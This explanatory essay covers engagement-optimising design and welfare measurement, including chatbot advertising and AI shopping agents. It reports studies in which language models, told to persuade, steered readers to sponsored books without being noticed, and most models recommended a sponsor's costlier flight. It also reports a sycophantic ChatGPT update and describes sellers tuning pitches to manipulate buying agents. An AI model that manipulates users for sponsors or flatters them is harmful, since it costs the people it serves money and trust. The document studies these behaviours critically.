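OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early.

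This account comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake and describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI released several changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It also gave no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice. Still, the case shows the pattern from the experiments occurring with real users.

### Adverts next to the answer

ChatGPT began showing adverts in the United States on February 9, 2026. By late October, the system covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has good reason to try to raise it.

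Advertisers pay each time somebody sees or clicks on an advert. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, and explains that an auction weighs bids by relevance. Suppose somebody asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0, and a grocery delivery service bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The grocery service wins and, in a typical auction of this type, pays just enough to stay ahead, which is 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50.

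Weighting by relevance makes it harder to buy the top position for a poor match, as happened with the noisy kettle in the shop search example. But advertisers can also ask OpenAI to find the people most likely to buy, and those people may still regret the purchase.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Labelled adverts appear below the answer, and OpenAI keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers can't see people's conversations, but OpenAI chooses adverts using the conversation's topic and, unless the user turns this off, past chats. Adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see adverts, and those on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

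ChatGPT uses one language model to write answers and another to read the conversation and propose adverts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The separation matters because language models don't reliably ignore adverts they can read. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by doctors. Adding a clearly labelled drug advert raised the share of responses that chose that drug from 35 to 47.6 percent.

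If OpenAI chose between new versions of ChatGPT partly by how much advertising revenue they bring in, advertising could influence the answers even if the model never saw the adverts. A version that prolonged conversations about shopping might be chosen without favouring any advertiser. Outsiders could look for this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and comparing the answers.

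OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. Neither result shows whether people got better products or paid more for them. Other companies also use conversations to sell adverts. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose adverts for its AI search summaries, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations. It also reports that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, whom OpenAI already tries to exclude from seeing adverts.

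### When the chatbot does the selling

A chatbot's sales pitch has much more influence than an advert placed near its answer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models. The last column shows how well participants identified the sponsored books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

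| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade mattered, while conversation alone made little difference. Labels did not significantly weaken the instruction's effect. The models wrote at length about sponsored books, added caveats to the others or described them briefly and flatly, and tailored their case to the reader. Criticising the alternatives was more strongly associated with a sale than praising the sponsored book. Because the models seldom made things up, a ban on false claims would not prevent most of this persuasion.

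The evidence that participants were worse off is weaker. Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. This test would miss a fall in a book's value from 90 cents to 20, because the reader would take the dollar either way. Sponsored books were also picked at random from titles that matched the request, so a reader steered to one usually lost little. With loans or insurance, the second-best option may be far worse than the best. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of persuaded participants who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

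ChatGPT's ordinary adverts resemble the experiment's neutral placement more than its persuasion. In September, however, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking on an advert (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). A person who opens one has at least chosen to talk to a business, but the business has good reason to tune the chatbot's replies for sales, as El and Zou did.

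A model may also favour a sponsor when its instructions encourage this but do not require it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models such instructions and asked them to recommend flights. Eighteen recommended the sponsoring airline's flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. If the fares were $390 and $200, travellers who followed a model that recommended the sponsored flight half the time would pay an extra $95 on average.

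Rates varied by model, from 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. This resembles personalised pricing, although each flight costs everyone the same. All these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently.

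### Agents that buy for people

An AI agent can also work for the shopper by comparing products and placing the order. It doesn't tire of searching, and it has no leisure time for a spinning wheel to take up. It could read all 432 headphone listings in the British trial in less time than a person would need to read ten.

Agents have biases that sellers can exploit. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested leading models in a simulated shop, varying the products' details. A "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, which is more resistance than most human shoppers show. But the shop also controls a product's position on the page, which had a large effect, and the "Overall Pick" badge, which greatly raised a product's chances of being chosen. Small edits to a product's title also shifted what agents bought.

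Sellers can find such tricks far more easily for agents than for people. A seller needs about 15,000 human shoppers for each version to detect that a new title raises purchases from 10 to 11 percent. With a copy of the agent, the seller can run 15,000 trial purchases overnight and cancel every one before payment. A weakness in a popular model also affects everybody who uses it, whereas a phrase that works on one human shopper may annoy another. An update to the model can remove the weakness but can also create new ones, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that updates alone can move demand from one product to another. Some advertising is already aimed directly at agents. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures adverts in the online services that supply agents with data and tools.

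El and Zou point out that their method would be well suited to a market where language models shop on people's behalf. The main objection to their experiment, that its customers were language models, is much weaker when the real customers are language models too. A seller could train its pitches against the same model that will read them, and the person paying might never see the pitch.

How much an agent protects its user probably depends on what it can check without relying on the seller. It can add up the full price with delivery, compare it with ten other shops and read the returns policy, but to judge whether a jumper is soft it has to rely on the description or the reviews, and both can be manipulated. Who pays for the agent also matters. An agent that earns a commission from shops has the same conflict of interest as the flight-booking models, while one funded by subscriptions has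 more reason to find its user the cheaper flight.

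## How can a company optimise for welfare itself?

A company that wants to know whether its customers are better off can start by asking them. Asking is cheap, but it changes nothing by itself. Using the answers to decide what the software does costs more, and there is less evidence on how well that works.

### Asking people

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already surveyed people about individual items, for example by asking a random viewer whether a post was worth their time. Nobody would answer that question about everything they see, so platforms train a model on the answers they get to predict how people would answer about other items.

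One platform's predictions of people's answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their real answers. Such predictions are a poor guide to any single post, but they still help a feed choose among many. If a feed picks the highest-scoring of 100 posts, and the scores follow a bell curve, its pick will on average be half a standard deviation better than a random post. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 percent.

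Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Nearly everybody picks 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which is probably why YouTube has offered a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Broad questions about life are much harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company needs about 6,300 answers from each group in an experiment to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, and about 157,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. Answers to narrower questions change more. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2 percent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change.

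A company can also ask about regret, for example by asking people in the morning how much of last night's viewing they would choose again, though by then they will have forgotten some of it.

### Running the test for longer

Some harm appears only after a normal A/B test has ended. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the early result was the opposite of the long-term effect.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
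|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group, including those against clickbait | Views of posts rose by about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

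A two-week test would have led both companies to the wrong decision, even by their own standards. People seem to tire slowly of clickbait and pointless notifications. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures about 29 percent of the total and a three-month test about 88 percent.

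Long experiments are rare because each one delays a decision, but at least seven platforms have run experiments lasting three months or more. These experiments usually track use and revenue, which can look good even when people want to stop using the platform but can't. Adding a few survey questions to an experiment already running would take little extra work and would help to identify those people.

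### Predicting the long run from the short run

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome from several short-run signals. Suppose a streaming service wants to know how satisfied people will be in six months. It takes old records of subscribers' first two weeks, matches them with a survey the same people answered six months later, and finds the formula that fits best:

predicted satisfaction = 4 + 0.5 × (programmes finished) − 0.2 × (nights watching after midnight)

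It then tests a new recommender for two weeks. People with the old recommender finish 4 programmes and stay up late twice, which gives a prediction of 5.6. People with the new one finish 5 and stay up late three times, which gives 5.9. The estimated long-run effect is therefore a gain of 0.3.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this estimate. The company must assign people to the two groups at random. The change must affect the long-run outcome only through the signals in the formula. And the link between signals and outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old records.

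The second assumption fails if the new recommender gets people to finish more programmes by starting the next episode before they can stop it, and they come to resent this. Neither signal measures resentment, so the formula predicts a gain while satisfaction falls. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) notes that adding signals makes the assumption easier to defend, but the experts at the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues distrusted elaborate indices because nobody could explain why the values had changed.

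Old records can also mislead because people with a lot of free time watch more and stay subscribed longer. A recommender that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so it may not keep them subscribed. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on how many adverts to play, and researchers compared its results with predictions based on ordinary records. The predictions were often wrong about the size of the effect and sometimes about its direction.

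Other tests have gone better. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the effect on revenue predicted after the first month was indistinguishable from the actual effect over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation software. The two agreed about 95 percent of the time.

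That figure makes the index look better than it is. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79 percent deserved launching on the 63-day results, and it identified 65 percent of all the versions that deserved launching. Together these figures imply that only about one version in ten deserved launching, so a rule of never launching would have agreed about 90 percent of the time. However, the index never recommended a version that significantly harmed the metric.

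These successes concern business outcomes. A company could build an index for satisfaction or sleep in the same way, but checking it would require many long experiments that measured satisfaction or sleep. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to check an index even for revenue.

### A weight or a floor

Once a company can measure welfare, it has to decide how much the measure counts. It can include welfare in a weighted score, so that a large enough gain in engagement makes up for any loss of welfare. Or it can set a minimum level of welfare, rule out every option below it, and pick the most engaging of the rest.

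In this invented example, a video service is choosing how its app moves from one video to the next. The weighted score is minutes plus 5 times satisfaction, and the satisfaction floor is 6 out of 10.

| Option | Minutes a day | Satisfaction | Weighted score | Above the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay without breaks | 70 | 3 | **85** | No |
| Autoplay with reminders | 50 | 6 | 80 | **Yes, and the most minutes** |
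| Tap to play the next video | 38 | 8 | 78 | Yes |
| Daily limit unless switched off | 25 | 9 | 70 | Yes |

The weighted score selects autoplay without breaks, and the floor selects autoplay with reminders. Doubling the weight on satisfaction to 10 would select tapping, with a score of 118. But if engineers then got autoplay without breaks to hold people for 90 minutes, it would score 120 and be selected again. A weight therefore gives weak protection against a system that keeps finding new ways to raise engagement.

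A floor has the opposite weakness, because exceeding the minimum earns no credit. Tapping would raise satisfaction by 2 points at a loss of only 12 minutes, yet the company ignores it. The software will also tend to choose options that only just pass, some of them because of survey errors. The company should therefore set the floor somewhat above the level it wants. It also has to check groups separately, because the average can look acceptable even when a few users are seriously harmed.

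Uğurel and Yabe tested floors in a simulated city where 250 travellers chose leisure trips. One floor allowed the recommender to suggest a place only if the traveller was unlikely to regret it much compared with the best alternative. An ordinary recommender raised the average benefit of a trip from 0.05 to 0.09, and the one with this floor raised it to 0.24. A recommender with perfect knowledge of people's tastes reached 0.38, so the floor achieved about half of the possible improvement. With the floor, recommendations left 31 percent of travellers worse off, down from 40 percent. Stricter floors did less well because they blocked too many good suggestions. The researchers wrote the simulated travellers' tastes themselves, so the results are weak evidence about real cities.

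### Working out what people would want on reflection

Surveys reach few people, so researchers have looked in ordinary behaviour for signs of what people want on reflection. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues use the timing of return visits. They suggest that a session full of irresistible clips may bring somebody back within hours, while a useful one leaves them more likely to return even long afterwards.

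In the model, every past visit adds two terms to the rate at which a person returns:

return rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a × b × e^(−bt) + A × B × e^(−Bt))

Here t is the time since the visit, a is the impulsive pull of what the person saw, and A is its considered value. The rates b and B set how fast each effect fades, and b is larger than B. Suppose a and A are both 0.4, b is 4 and B is 1, with time in days. Right after the visit, the impulsive term is 1.6 and the considered term is 0.4. A day later they are about 0.03 and 0.15, so most of the remaining effect comes from considered value. The software can estimate which kinds of content a person values by comparing how quickly the effects of different sessions fade, and then rank content by its considered value alone.

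Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible in principle if the content of a session doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Real feeds probably break that condition, because they adapt to each visit. The method also fails when both effects fade at the same speed. A lasting compulsion would look like lasting value, and the researchers say they do not model addiction.

They tested the method only on data generated by their own model. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform could pool people with similar tastes, but would then learn less about each of them.

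*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In its model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two. The key assumption is that they give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, so an item that people choose eagerly but rate poorly must have mostly temptation value.

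The model also includes what else the person could be doing. The next table uses invented numbers for examples from the paper and gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 in people's choices. The person takes the recommendation if its choice score is higher than the alternative's. The alternative is either online gambling (enrichment 1, choice score 4.75) or revising for an exam (enrichment 9, choice score 4.5).

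| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment gained if the alternative is gambling | Enrichment gained if the alternative is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 (the person gambles) | 9 (the person revises) |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

Recommending the most enriching item, such as a lecture, fails when the person would rather gamble than watch it. A popular science show is a better recommendation for that person because they will watch it. For a student with work to do, the lecture is the best recommendation because the student will ignore it and go back to work.

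Anwar and colleagues found that their recommender beat simpler ones in simulations, including one built on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. They had to simulate the choices, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, so they have not shown that the recommender works on live users. A company would also need to estimate how worthwhile people's alternatives are, which it could do with a survey. A bigger obstacle is that, in the student's case, the company would have to recommend something in the hope that the customer will leave.

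### Letting people steer

User controls avoid this guesswork by letting people say what they want, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues reported that at most a few percent of users do. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden. A helpful setting therefore does little for most users if it is off by default.

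*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious control at Meta. When somebody objects to a post, a language model suggests specific reasons, such as the topic or the style. The system stores the person's answer as a written profile and uses it to adjust the feed. It combines both of the rules above by removing posts that clearly conflict with the profile, then ranking the rest by a weighted sum of fit and predicted engagement.

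In an A/B test lasting several months, the full system reduced dislikes by 2.74 percent and dismissed posts by 1.70 percent. Another group, given only the new feedback buttons, clicked on them more but saw no significant improvement in their feeds, so buttons are of little use unless the ranking responds. The researchers, who work for Meta, acknowledge that people who never give feedback will mostly get the ordinary feed. Typing a request might suit some people better. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd liked describing what they wanted in their own words and did not find it significantly more effort, but such a small group of film enthusiasts is unlikely to be typical.

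Independent re-ranking goes further by letting someone other than the platform choose the objective. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of consenting users. For a week, the extension moved down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale. They also reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while scrolling, though neither effect was detectable in a survey afterwards. Engagement did not change significantly.

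*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives promoted posts that might bridge political divides, and another added reliable news. The table combines the results for all five alternatives.

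| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Index of political polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Reported experience of social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No detectable change |

The rise on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximising time spent, so a company can sometimes change its objective without reducing time spent. But the new rankings made people's experience slightly worse. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or showed posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that such content can be unpleasant and that it replaced posts people valued. Re-ranking Twitter by what people said they wanted to see had nearly the opposite result. It made the feed more pleasant but didn't make people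 feel warmer towards opponents. Somebody has to decide whether a feed should serve its reader or society, and better measurement can't settle that.

These experiments may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on computers and writers had no reason to change what they posted. They are also getting harder to run. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites the cost of building extensions, the need to find willing users, and platforms' growing restrictions on access.

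### What happened when YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics

In 2012 YouTube changed its main metric from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks depend mostly on a video's title and picture, whereas watch time also depends on the video itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but more people kept using the site in the long run. YouTube later began surveying viewers about their satisfaction, trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer, and used the predictions in its ranking. Several platforms said that at least one such model was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

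Facebook had less success when it changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". It gave more weight to comments and other signs of conversation, especially between friends and family. In a test against a group that kept the old ranking, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing.

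The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new metric rewarded outrage, and that European political parties had told the company they were posting more negative material to keep their reach. The problem resembles the one with replies on X, since people comment on posts that anger them as well as on family news. Facebook's test could easily have missed the problem, because publishers' angrier posts would also have reached people who were shown the old ranking. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

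### Where better measurement isn't enough

A survey answer can become a target too. Publishers can't know which viewers a platform will survey, so faking answers would be harder than fishing for replies, but they can learn what the prediction model scores highly. Groups of users already coordinate to bury posts by reporting or blocking them, and some platforms limit how much such signals count. Companies can also choose a question because its answers suit them. Former employees said that Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That use was benign, but a company could just as easily pick a question that makes its product look good.

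Average satisfaction can also rise because unhappy users leave and stop answering surveys. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate a service 8 and the other 20 rate it 3, for an average of 7. If ten of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 7.4 although nobody is happier. A company can avoid this by surveying everyone it assigned to an experiment, including those who left, but people who leave rarely answer. Even in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end.

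Restraint by one company may also help a rival more than it helps the user. If a video app stops autoplay at midnight, a viewer who goes to bed benefits, but one who opens another app is no better off, and the first company loses advertising revenue. A rule that covers every app removes this problem, and it could also help people who use a platform only because everybody else does.

None of these methods was designed for workers. A company can't infer workers' preferences from how often they return, because people come back to work for the wages. A warehouse could ask a random sample of pickers after each shift whether anything hurt and whether they felt able to take a break. But pickers who fear a write-up may not answer honestly unless a union or an outside researcher holds the data and the company sees only averages.

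When a company loses from the harm it causes, good measurement may be enough to make it change. Clickbait drove Facebook's users away, and Gap's stable schedules raised sales, so both companies had a reason to act once somebody had run a long enough experiment. But a company can profit from personal prices and couriers' unpaid waiting, and better measurement then gives it no reason to stop. These cases need outside rules, such as laws on personalised pricing or requirements to pay couriers for waiting time.

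Setting safe work rates takes both law and bargaining. A quota law can require disclosure and protect breaks, but a legislature can't set a safe pace for every job in every building. A union can negotiate the pace for each job, insist on seeing the injury data, and reopen the agreement when new equipment arrives. App drivers have a harder time bargaining because the federal law protecting unions does not cover independent contractors, but Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 gave ride-hailing drivers a way to bargain together.
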